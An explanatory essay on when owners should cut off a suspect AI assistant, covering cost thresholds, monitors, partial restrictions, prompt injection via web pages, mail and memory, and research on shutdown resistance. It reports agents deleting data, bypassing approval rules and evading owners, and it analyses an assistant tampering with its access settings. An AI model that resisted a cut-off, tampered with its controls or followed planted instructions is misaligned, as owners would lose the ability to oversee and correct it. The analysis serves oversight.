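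They tested it on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when questions carried a large penalty. In one version of the guessing game, it scored −0.96 at the highest penalty, while never asking would have scored 0. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals.

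These experiments were about asking people, but an agent that reads a device also needs good probabilities. The 0.7 in the hotel example is only the assistant's estimate. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) finds that calibrated estimates are key to deciding when to stop looking and act. An agent is calibrated if about 70 per cent of the claims it considers 70 per cent likely are true. An overconfident assistant would cancel the colleague's room without seeing any need for the email.

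### A rule for a suspected fault

The owner faces a similar choice when the assistant may be faulty. They can cut it off now or leave it running, and they don't know which is right. Cutting access pays if

p·e·H > (1 − p)·V·T + R

where:

- p is the probability that the fault is real
- e is the share of the harm that the cut-off would prevent
- H is the harm if the owner does nothing
- V is the value of the assistant's work per hour
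- T is the number of hours it stays cut off
- R is the cost of restoring access

The left side is the harm the owner can expect to avoid, and the right side is the work they can expect to lose plus the burden of reconnecting. The lost work counts only if the assistant is working properly, on the assumption that a faulty one would produce nothing useful.

Suppose the owner sees a strange payment request in the drafts folder and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a real fault. The fault could cost $20,000, and a cut-off would prevent 80 per cent of that, so the expected saving is 0.05 × 0.8 × $20,000 = $800. The assistant's work is worth $40 an hour, and there is a 95 per cent chance that nothing is wrong, so the expected loss is 0.95 × $40 = $38 for each hour of the cut-off, plus $100 to restore access. The cut-off is therefore worth it if it lasts less than about 18 hours.

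The cut-off period, T, has to be long enough for somebody to find out what is wrong. If the assistant returns with the fault still there, the cut-off has only postponed the harm. The owner therefore can't make containment worthwhile simply by choosing a short T.

With the same figures, the owner can also work out how strong a suspicion would justify a cut-off of a given length:

| Length of the cut-off | It pays if the probability of a fault is above |
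|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.9% |
| 8 hours | 2.6% |
| 24 hours | 6.3% |
| 3 days | 16% |
| 1 week | 30% |

Lost evidence also belongs on the right side. If the cut-off would also make the assistant miss the duplicate hotel booking, the loss from cutting off a healthy assistant rises by $140, and the limit falls from 18 hours to about 15.

Computer-security researchers weighed similar trade-offs long before AI agents. *Cost Models*, part of a 2000 paper on detecting network intruders, compares the damage an attack would do with the cost of responding, and recommends logging the attack without responding if the response would cost more. It adds a penalty for disrupting a legitimate user by mistake. It also allows for damage done before the response begins, which is one reason e is usually below 1. If the owner notices the fault late and can prevent only 40 per cent of the harm, the limit in the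 example drops to about 8 hours.

Doctors use the same kind of rule to decide whether to treat a patient who might have a disease. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed five studies of tuberculosis. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and the treatment suggest treating a patient whose probability of having tuberculosis is as low as 2 or 3 per cent. Most doctors say they would wait until the probability reached 20 to 50 per cent. One explanation in the review is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they allow.

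An owner may be reluctant for the same reason. According to the table, an eight-hour cut-off is justified even if the assistant is 97 per cent likely to be innocent, which many people would find excessive. They could be right, since the calculation may leave something out. For example, $40 an hour may not cover the trouble of explaining to clients why nobody is replying.

### When the harm is irreversible

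The rule treats a 5 per cent chance of losing $20,000 the same as a certain loss of $1,000. That is reasonable for a company that faces many such risks, but less so for a household that could lose all its savings or the only copy of its family photographs.

One remedy is to limit the probability of a serious loss as well as the average loss. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes such a rule for agents that act on stored information. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is below a set limit and no greater than the loss from abstaining, and if the probability of a loss above the limit is small enough.

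An owner could decide not to accept more than a 1 per cent chance of losing the photographs. If the chance were 5 per cent, they would cut the assistant off and, instead of applying the 18-hour limit, keep it disconnected until somebody found enough evidence to bring the probability below 1 per cent. With the figures above, a week's cut-off costs about $6,500 on average to prevent an expected loss of $800. That may be worth spending to protect photographs the household couldn't replace, though not to protect money it could.

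Making the harm reversible in advance is usually cheaper. If the photographs are also on a drive that the assistant can't reach, H may be only the $200 cost of copying them back. The expected saving from a cut-off is then $8, which is less than the cost of restoring access, so the owner can leave the assistant running while they investigate.

The rule also assumes that the assistant's work is equally valuable every hour, but a visa application may be due during the cutoff. The owner should check the assistant's pending jobs before deciding how long the cutoff will last, and do any urgent ones by hand.

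### When the probability is unknown

Most owners couldn't say whether the chance of a fault is 2 per cent or 10, but they don't always need to know. If they can check the assistant in an hour, any chance of a fault above 0.9 per cent justifies cutting it off during the check. They need to be much surer there is a fault if the repair would take a week.

When it isn't clear whether to leave an AI alone or cut it off, the owner should often check first. Doctors face a similar choice about when to test before treating. For an HIV patient in hospital who was seriously ill with possible tuberculosis of the lungs, one study that de Rooij and colleagues describe supported testing first if the chance of tuberculosis was between 0.08 and 23 per cent. Below that range, even a positive test wouldn't justify treatment, and above it, doctors should treat the patient even if the test was negative.

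Suppose the laptop's owner is considering a 24-hour cut-off, which is worthwhile if the probability of a fault is above 6.3 per cent. They could first compare the assistant's log with the mail it sent. If the check catches 90 per cent of real faults and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy assistants, it is worth doing when that probability is between about 0.7 and 37.5 per cent. At 5 per cent, checking and acting on the result is worth about $615 more than leaving the assistant alone. This assumes that the check is free and that no harm happens during it. Turning off the Wi-Fi for half an hour while checking nearly rules out harm from outgoing mail, and turning it back on costs much less than replacing every credential.

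Even a fairly accurate automatic alarm doesn't settle whether containment is worth it. Suppose the assistant has a real fault on 10 days out of 10,000. The alarm catches 9 of those faults, but it also sounds on 2 per cent of the other days, or about 200 days. When the owner hears it, the chance of a real fault is 9 in 209, or about 4 per cent.

The value of an alarm also depends on what happens after it. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) considers alarms that restart an agent when it seems likely to fail. One example in the paper keeps the quality of the alarm fixed and varies the chance that the restarted agent will succeed. If a restart never works, using the alarm lowers the success rate by 5 points. If a restart works 10 per cent of the time, the alarm makes no difference, and at 80 per cent it raises the success rate by 35 points.

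According to *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), such an intervention helps only when the agent's failure rate exceeds d/(r + d), where r is the share of failing runs that it rescues and d is the share of successful runs that it spoils. If it rescues 40 per cent and spoils 20 per cent, the threshold is one third. The paper recommends estimating these rates with a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with the intervention switched on for some and off for others.

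A pilot that size can easily miss a rare fault, as can the trial replies after a reconnection, so finding no faults isn't enough if one might empty a bank account.

*RESCUE* (2026) calculates how many false alarms are acceptable when software stops a robot partway through a task. It divides the cost saved by stopping failures early by the extra cost of each false alarm, including the reset and the new attempt. The same calculation can be applied to the laptop. With an eight-hour cut-off, catching a real fault saves $15,900 after subtracting the cost of restoring access, and a false alarm costs $420. The owner could therefore accept about 38 false alarms for each real one, though in practice they would probably start ignoring the alarm long before reaching that number.

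### A smaller cut may pay for longer

The calculations so far compare full access with none. Suppose the owner only stops the assistant from sending anything. This might prevent 60 per cent of the harm instead of 80, but cost $10 an hour in lost work instead of $40. With a 5 per cent chance of a fault and the same cost of restoring access, the full cut-off is better if it will last less than about 7 hours. From 7 to about 53 hours, the ban on sending is better. For longer periods, neither is worth it unless the owner has found more reason for suspicion.

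The partial restriction also lets the owner collect evidence. The assistant can keep drafting replies, and the drafts may show whether the fault is real.

But many products don't give their users this option. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 reported incidents and concluded that people lack controls between handing a task over completely and switching the agent off.

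They started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for incidents tagged as "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They excluded 255 because the system wasn't a deployed agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure didn't arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

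Two researchers described what went wrong in 200 of the incidents, and the team grouped those descriptions into 12 types of failure over more than sixteen rounds of revision. The two researchers then independently classified the same fifth of the incidents, with good agreement, and divided the rest between them. They also recorded whether the user had been involved at every step (453 incidents) or the agent had taken the lead (242).

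Three of the types bear directly on cutting an agent off:

| Type of failure | Incidents | Agent had taken the lead |
|---|---|---|
| The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| The user saw the failure but had no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| The user tried to stop the agent or hand over to a person, and it didn't work | 42 | 17 |

In one of the 60 cases, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds. No owner could have cut it off in time, so e was close to zero and only an earlier restriction would have helped. The 42 include the case of Summer Yue's inbox. Wang and colleagues say the agent permanently deleted more than 200 emails before she reached her computer, but the AI Incident Database records only an attempt.

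People who regained control generally did so by some means outside the conversation with the agent. When an Amazon Alexa began playing loud music at 2 a.m. in an empty flat in Germany, its owner couldn't stop it from his phone, and the police went in and unplugged it. Companies also often had only blunt remedies. The design company Figma switched off an entire AI tool after finding that it kept reproducing Apple's weather app.

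The 695 incidents can't show how common any of this is, because they include only publicly reported cases, and severe or newsworthy ones are probably overrepresented. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests they missed more than 200 overall. They also define "agent" broadly enough to include companion chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot, so many of the incidents have little to do with personal devices. They didn't count how many products had an intermediate control that the user hadn't found.

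OpenClaw users describe something similar, though. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, used GPT-5 mini to classify 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had tried OpenClaw. When posters described what the agent delivered, they had mostly got what they cared about, but when they described supervising it, they mostly hadn't. They were often concerned with the conditions they set for a job, such as its cost, what the agent could reach and when it had to ask. Reddit posters aren't typical of all users, and frustration with supervision may be a common reason to post.

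### Four partial restrictions

An owner who does have intermediate controls can choose among restrictions that keep different evidence and actions:

| Restriction | Evidence it keeps | Actions it keeps | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Everything the assistant could read before | Searching, summarising, drafting replies in the chat | Private data can still leak |
| Approval before acting | Everything | Anything the owner approves | The owner approves without reading, or a dangerous action needs no approval |
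| No outbound messages | Everything already on the device or arriving there | Editing files and the owner's calendar | Deleted or altered files |
| Separate device or account | Only what the owner shares with it | Anything the new account allows | Harm done through that account, or through a credential that reaches further than intended |

Read-only access prevents the assistant from buying something when it was only asked for information. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that could only report would have returned a list. But the owner can't take back what the assistant has already read. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private.

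Requiring approval preserves the most evidence and the widest choice of actions, but researchers have measured the delays it causes and how fatigue leads people to click through requests. The requirement also has to cover the actions that could do harm. In another of the 695 incidents, someone tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records, and the agent didn't need approval for the export.

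A ban on outbound messages protects against accidents as well as attackers. In 2018, an Alexa in Portland recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees, apparently after mistaking it for a command. The ban doesn't protect files on the device. Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's cache, erased a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. An owner worried about deletion would need to separately withdraw the AI's permission to delete files, or keep a backup.

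An assistant with a separate account or device sees much less, but the owner can forward whatever it needs. Forwarding the hotel's confirmation would provide the $140 worth of information without giving the assistant access to the mailbox. The account also needs its own limited permissions. Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The agent that deleted the database in nine seconds had a token that its owner had issued for managing web domains but that could also delete data.

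### Why reading can be dangerous

Even read-only access, which seems the safest of these restrictions, can be dangerous if the assistant can see private data, read material from strangers and send data out. For example, a web page about tax allowances could carry a hidden instruction to put figures from the latest tax return into a request to another website. The assistant has permission both to read the return and to visit the site. Jin and colleagues include this kind of attack, which combines a browser with a file tool, in their list of attacks on OpenClaw.

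The chain breaks if the assistant works without the tax folder, reads only documents the owner wrote, or has no route to the outside. Closing that route means blocking web requests, calendar invitations and shared folders as well as email.

Mailbox access makes containment harder because a mailbox contains private data and anyone can send a message to it. If the assistant can also send mail, a malicious message could trick it into leaking that data. For most owners, the easiest safeguard is to withhold permission to send. The assistant can still read mail and draft messages for the owner to send.

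Avoiding strange websites doesn't remove all the untrusted material either. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco finding that 26 per cent of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills had at least one vulnerability. A planted instruction can also stay in the assistant's memory, so the three ingredients don't have to be present at the same time. If the assistant saves a hidden instruction from a web page on Monday, and the owner replaces its web access with mailbox access on Tuesday, the assistant could still follow the instruction once it can send mail. The owner should inspect its memory before granting the new access.

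## Would an AI accept being cut off?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. In his example, a robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the argument from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, where he applies it equally to curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi.

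The argument only partly applies to a cut-off, because a cut-off leaves the agent running. Losing the mailbox is as bad for the laptop assistant's job as shutdown if that job is to answer mail, but makes no difference if it is to sort photographs. Conitzer describes seeking power as a generalisation of self-preservation, since an agent that has shut down has no power. A cut-off removes some of the agent's power, and the agent has a reason to resist to the extent that its goal depends on what it would lose.

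In one way a cut-off is harder to enforce than a shutdown, because the agent is still running. An agent that has lost only its mailbox token can look for another way to finish the job, such as a browser that is still signed in. It may do this without any hostile intent, simply because it treats the rejected token like any other error.

Some philosophers doubt that Russell's argument covers as many goals as he suggests. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, and one could be to respect people's wishes. Staying on would help with the coffee but might conflict with those wishes. Alexander Turner and colleagues argue mathematically that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what holds for most rearrangements of an agent's goals is weak evidence of how the agent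 will behave.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar base their argument on training instead. In Thorstad's account, they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Shutdown is only one of many options in an unfamiliar situation, and most of those goals favour something else. Thorstad considers the assumption implausible because trained agents generalise. An assistant that has learned not to delete the owner's contracts probably won't delete the owner's will, even if its training never included a will.

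In tests, some models have resisted shutdown, though Thorstad notes that all sides regard this evidence as highly limited.

### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In the game, an agent considering an action has three choices. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and wait for them to allow the action or switch it off. The agent's only aim is to get the best result for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

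Suppose the laptop assistant is considering whether to cancel a subscription that looks unused. With probability 0.8 the cancellation is worth +10 to the owner, and with probability 0.2 it is worth −20, because somebody in the family relies on the subscription. If the owner always judges correctly, the average results are:

- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for the owner: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

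Waiting is better because the owner's answer carries information, as the hotel's confirmation email did in the earlier example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the owner judges perfectly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

Real owners make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the cancellation is good or bad, waiting is worth:

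0.8 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.2 × 20 × ε = 8 − 12ε

This is more than 4 only when ε is below one third, so it is still worth asking an owner who is wrong a quarter of the time, but not one who answers by tossing a coin.

The limit also depends on how confident the agent is. With the same gain and loss:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting is better if the owner's error rate is below |
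|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

An agent that is completely certain has a reason to wait only if the person never makes mistakes. Not waiting can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But not waiting is dangerous when the agent is overconfident. If the assistant puts the probability at 0.99 when it is 0.8, it will bypass an owner who is wrong 5 per cent of the time, even though asking that owner would nearly double the average result.

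An owner can also be too cautious. If the owner never allows a bad cancellation but refuses half of the good ones, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 = 4, no better than acting at once.

For an agent whose uncertainty follows a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here Δ is how much better waiting is than the best alternative. U is the action's value to the person, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the agent's belief about U. π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, so E[π′(U)] measures how strongly the person's permission depends on that value. P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess. If the switch operates at random, like a power cut, permission doesn't depend on value, so the first term is zero and waiting can't be better than the alternatives. *A Game-Theoretic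 Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

Developers can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent less certain than its evidence warrants produces less value for the person, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

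The result also requires that the agent aim to benefit the person, which people worried about a faulty agent can't take for granted. Asking must also lose little value. In the subscription example, a delay that lost more than 4 would cancel the advantage of waiting for a perfect judge, and such a delay may occur if the owner is asleep.

Another limitation, especially relevant to personal devices, is that the person is the only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if there are other sources, an agent may have a reason to disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself. For example, if a mailbox contains messages showing who uses the subscription, the assistant has a reason to keep its access until it has read them.

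### When the agent knows more than the owner

The original game assumes the person knows everything the agent knows. This is often false on a personal device, since an assistant may have read years of mail that the owner has forgotten. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets each side see only part of the situation.

In their first example, an owner wants to delete some files. The owner knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant has code to do the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The owner doesn't know this. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

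| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, an owner with version 1.0 faces either +3 or −5 and sensibly refuses. An owner with version 2.0 faces −1 or +5 and agrees. The average over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The assistant does best by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The owner gives the same answers as before, but legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, which raises the average to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So an agent can have a reason to bypass its owner even when it shares the owner's aims and the owner reasons perfectly.

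If the owner knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without any loss. If the assistant knows everything the owner knows, it never needs to defer. It might seem to follow that telling the owner more would always lead to more deference, but Garber and colleagues show that it can lead to less. In their second example there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

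| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the owner can see only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. An owner who sees a 1 refuses, because running unknown code would lose on average. The assistant does best by asking every time, which gives an average result of 1.

Now suppose the owner can see the full version number. On version 1.1, the owner will agree because the possible gain of 3 outweighs the possible loss of 2, so code A will run there whether or not the assistant asks. On version 1.0, the owner still refuses in case the code is type B, so asking about code A only loses the gain of 1. The assistant therefore does best to run code A without asking. The average result rises to 4/3, even though the assistant consults the better-informed owner less often.

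The owner is better off by these figures, so less deference isn't always bad. But Garber and colleagues caution that such numbers may not capture everything a person wants. For example, an owner may care about being asked, which isn't counted in the tables.

They also show that an agent with less information may defer less, so an owner who withdraws the mailbox can't assume that the assistant will check with them more often. It is safer to have the assistant pass on the evidence. If it can communicate everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the owner without making the outcome worse. Limited communication is less reliable, and in one of their constructions, allowing the agent a single extra message changes it from always asking to hardly ever asking. An owner deciding about the subscription should therefore see the relevant emails as well as the assistant's one-line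 summary.

Like the original game, this one has a single round, no penalty for asking questions, a rational person, and an agent that shares the person's payoff. Garber and colleagues leave open how often cases like their examples arise in practice.

### Learning from interruptions

An agent might also learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about an off switch. Orseau and Armstrong study this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which looks at reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to switch the robot off and carry it back inside, so it gets nothing. A box from outside is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though nobody meant to teach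 it that.

Similarly, suppose an owner often cuts off an assistant when it sends replies during the day, but the owner is asleep at night. If the assistant learns from which jobs it completes, it could learn to send replies at night.

Orseau and Armstrong propose treating the interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, imposed from outside, and keeping it out of what the agent learns about the task. A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prevent interruptions or seek them.

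Whether this works depends on the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. After each step, they update the estimate using the reward received, r, plus a discounted estimate for the next step:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × (the value of the best next action)
- Sarsa uses r + γ × (the value of the next action the agent actually took)

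γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If an interruption forces the robot to stop, Sarsa includes the forced stop in its estimate, which makes going outside look worse. Q-learning ignores it and is already safely interruptible. Sarsa becomes so if its update uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

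These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the agent must still explore enough to learn its task. The proofs therefore require that the button sometimes fails to interrupt the agent early on, with the chance of success rising towards certainty over time. An owner would be unlikely to accept that in an emergency stop. The proofs also assume the reward is correct, so they don't help with an agent that has learned the wrong task.

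Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses such methods, so the proofs offer little assurance about the laptop assistant. Scheduled interruptions are another open problem. If an owner cuts the assistant off at 2 a.m. every day, it should save its work beforehand, but an agent that acts as if it won't be interrupted has no reason to.

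### Thornley's theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats this as a special case of the assistance game, a family of models that includes the Off-Switch Game.

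Thornley's theorem, as Thorstad presents it, shows why the three requirements are hard to combine. It makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better outcome.
- It is indifferent to shifts of probability between outcomes it considers equally good.
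- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

Such an agent compares the outcomes it expects with the button pressed and unpressed. It will press the button itself if it prefers the first, and reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers the second. We could expect it to leave the button alone only if it had no preference.

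The same reasoning applies to device access. Suppose the assistant can achieve a result worth 10 with the mailbox and 9 without it, and the owner will withdraw access with probability 0.5. If the assistant leaves the settings alone, its expected result is 9.5. If it tampers with them and reduces the probability to 0.1, its expected result is 9.9. Losing the mailbox makes only a small difference to the job, but tampering still has the higher expected value because it carries no penalty.

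Thorstad's main objection is that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. When a person asks an agent to shut down, the agent learns that the person probably has a good reason, so it should expect worse results from carrying on. An agent that cares about people's wishes also won't be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, so the last assumption fails.

Thornley argues that it would be hard to create an agent that always does what people want, or to train one to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that an agent can be far from perfectly obedient and still care enough about people not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

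Thorstad is writing about existential catastrophe, where a warning gives an agent a very strong reason to stop, and a household cut-off gives a much weaker one. Under the rule for suspected faults, an owner can be right to cut off an assistant that is very probably working properly, so an assistant that knew this would still conclude that its work was probably fine.

Thornley's own solution is to give the agent preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. It would prefer a productive hour to a wasted hour, but would have no preference between an hour and a day. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents along these lines in simple grid games, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. They rewarded the agents for collecting as many coins as they could in whatever time they had, and for choosing the different lengths equally often.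 The agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. In one example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the longer game offers more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but the specially trained agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it could gain. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from counting coins, so they are knowingly trading some performance for safety.

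Even if that trade is worthwhile, it might not make an agent accept a cut-off. The assistant's run lasts just as long without the mailbox as with it, so this kind of agent can still prefer a run in which it keeps its access.

### An AI that stops itself

Conitzer proposes making shutdown an AI's primary goal. Useful work is a secondary goal, which the AI pursues if it can't get itself shut down. A weak AI couldn't reach its off switch, so it would do the work. A dangerously capable one would shut itself down before it did any harm.

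The design puts one sandbox inside another. Developers make the inner one weak on purpose, so that any ability that would worry them is enough to break out of it. A simple, fast off switch sits just outside the inner sandbox. The outer sandbox is as strong as they can make it, and the AI works through a narrow interface such as text messages.

Each dangerous ability needs its own way out of the inner sandbox. To detect unrestricted web access, developers could set up a public web page, tell the AI about it, and have any visit to the page shut the AI down. To detect skill at manipulating people, they could include puzzles about what people are thinking. These puzzles should be easier than manipulating a real person, so that the AI reaches the off switch first.

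Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025) is based on the same goal of being shut down. According to Conitzer, they also discuss letting an AI use dangerous abilities to reach a shutdown button, or giving it access to the button in return for completing tasks. In the second arrangement, shutdown can be the AI's only goal, and the AI completes tasks to earn it. Conitzer considers this exchange as an alternative, but in his main version the AI works because it has failed to reach the switch.

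The main objection to Goldstein and Robinson's goal is that an AI might pursue shutdown destructively. It could gather power to make sure its plan succeeds, or launch other AI systems to keep it switched off. Conitzer shares the goal and replies that the harmless route to shutdown must be the quickest, so that the AI reaches the off switch before it gains the means to do anything worse. This depends on developers foreseeing every dangerous ability, and Conitzer admits that they may not. If the button is offered as a reward, the AI must also expect people to keep their promise.

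Perhaps the biggest problem with Conitzer's design is how people would respond when it worked. If an AI shut itself down, its developers might strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the AI, repeating this until it was too capable for the safeguard to catch. Conitzer replies that restarting could be reasonable if developers first studied what had happened, and that any method based on shutting down a worrying AI has the same problem. His informal proof that the design is safe assumes that people stop building stronger systems after such a shutdown.

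A self-stopping AI could also stop at a bad time, such as when it solves one of the puzzles after people have depended on it for years. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an AI will either solve immediately or never solve.

The laptop's owner could borrow the web page idea without giving the assistant such a goal. They could leave a decoy password in a file the assistant has no reason to use, and set an alarm that revokes the assistant's real tokens if anything tries the password. Unlike Conitzer's AI, which would have a reason to set off the alarm, an ordinary assistant that recognised the decoy would have a reason to avoid it, so the decoy would mainly catch careless behaviour.

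### Why a cut-off shouldn't need the agent's consent

An owner can't see how confident the assistant is in its judgement, how reliable it thinks the owner is, or what its training taught it about interruptions. Past good behaviour doesn't guarantee that it would accept being cut off, because in the games an agent that has always asked can have a reason to stop asking once it becomes more confident or what the owner knows changes. Resistance wouldn't prove that the assistant was malicious, since the assistant in the file example bypasses its owner to get the owner a better result.

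Perez warns that a sufficiently capable system may act strategically against interruption. He finds real progress in engineering work on the problem, but no robust solution yet. Until there is one, a cut-off should work even if the system would prefer to continue.

*Human Control* (2023) models the agent's decision to obey separately from the shutdown itself. Most of the designs above are meant to improve that decision. But when the mail company revokes a token, the assistant loses access to the mailbox whatever it decides.

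Cooperation is still useful when the cut-off is enforced from outside. A cooperative assistant can save its work and list its queued jobs and sub-agents, which would spare the owner much of the search for remaining authority. If nothing urgent is happening, the owner can ask for that list before the cut-off and check it against the logs. They should revoke the token themselves even if the assistant reports that it has already disconnected.

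## Who may order a cut-off?

The laptop's owner can revoke the assistant's mailbox token without asking anyone. But other people may have good reason to want the assistant stopped. A client who receives a strange reply may notice the fault before the owner does, and if the laptop holds work documents, a leak would hurt the owner's employer.

The client can only complain. Five parties, including the owner, can actually cut an agent off from something:

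| Party | What they can see | What they can reach | Who loses if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | The device, its files and the records of each account | The device and every account they know about | The household and people waiting for a reply |
| An employer | Work devices, the company network and company accounts | The same, and a personal phone while it uses them | Employees and customers |
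| The maker of the operating system | Which programs run, if devices report it | One program on every device with that system | Everyone who uses the program |
| The AI provider | What the harness sends to the model and what the model answers | One customer's account, or a whole model | That customer, or all customers |
| The state | What companies report and investigators find | Companies, through legal orders | Possibly every user of a model |

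The owner sees more of what a single assistant does than anyone else and can usually cut off all of its powers. A mistaken cut-off mostly affects the owner's own household, which is a good reason to let owners act on weak evidence. Relying on the owner fails when the owner is asleep or on a plane. A partner at home can turn off the Wi-Fi or take the batteries out of the lock, but can't sign in to the owner's mail account, so a couple might agree in advance who may do what.

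Employers can often use management software to remove a program from a work laptop or lock the machine. They have less power over an employee's own phone. If the company blocks the phone from the office Wi-Fi, an AI agent on it can keep working over the mobile network. Withdrawing the phone's access to company mail and files is more effective because it works wherever the phone is.

Apple, Google and Microsoft can each block a program they consider malicious on a very large number of devices, but they don't see what the program is doing on each one. If the same version of OpenClaw were leaking one user's tax return and sorting another's photographs, a block would stop both.

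The AI provider receives everything the harness sends to the model, which may include an email with a planted instruction, so it could recognise an attack before the owner does and suspend only that owner's account. But the mailbox token would still work, and the harness could call another company's model. Customers also have little idea what a provider would do in an emergency. Perez found that no leading developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running. He cites a review of thirty deployed agent systems in which Leon Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related items.

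Of those who might order a cut-off, a government usually knows the least about any particular laptop, but its order can affect the most people. For example, one government's order about foreign nationals led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone.

### The OpenClaw bans of early 2026

Employers were the first to act against OpenClaw on a large scale. In February 2026, the South Korean technology companies Kakao, Naver and Karrot restricted it at work, reportedly to protect company information. Kakao's restriction covered its network and work devices. A Meta executive told reporters anonymously that he had warned his team to keep OpenClaw off their usual work laptops or risk losing their jobs. He considered the software unpredictable and feared a privacy breach. His account concerns one team, so it doesn't establish a company-wide ban.

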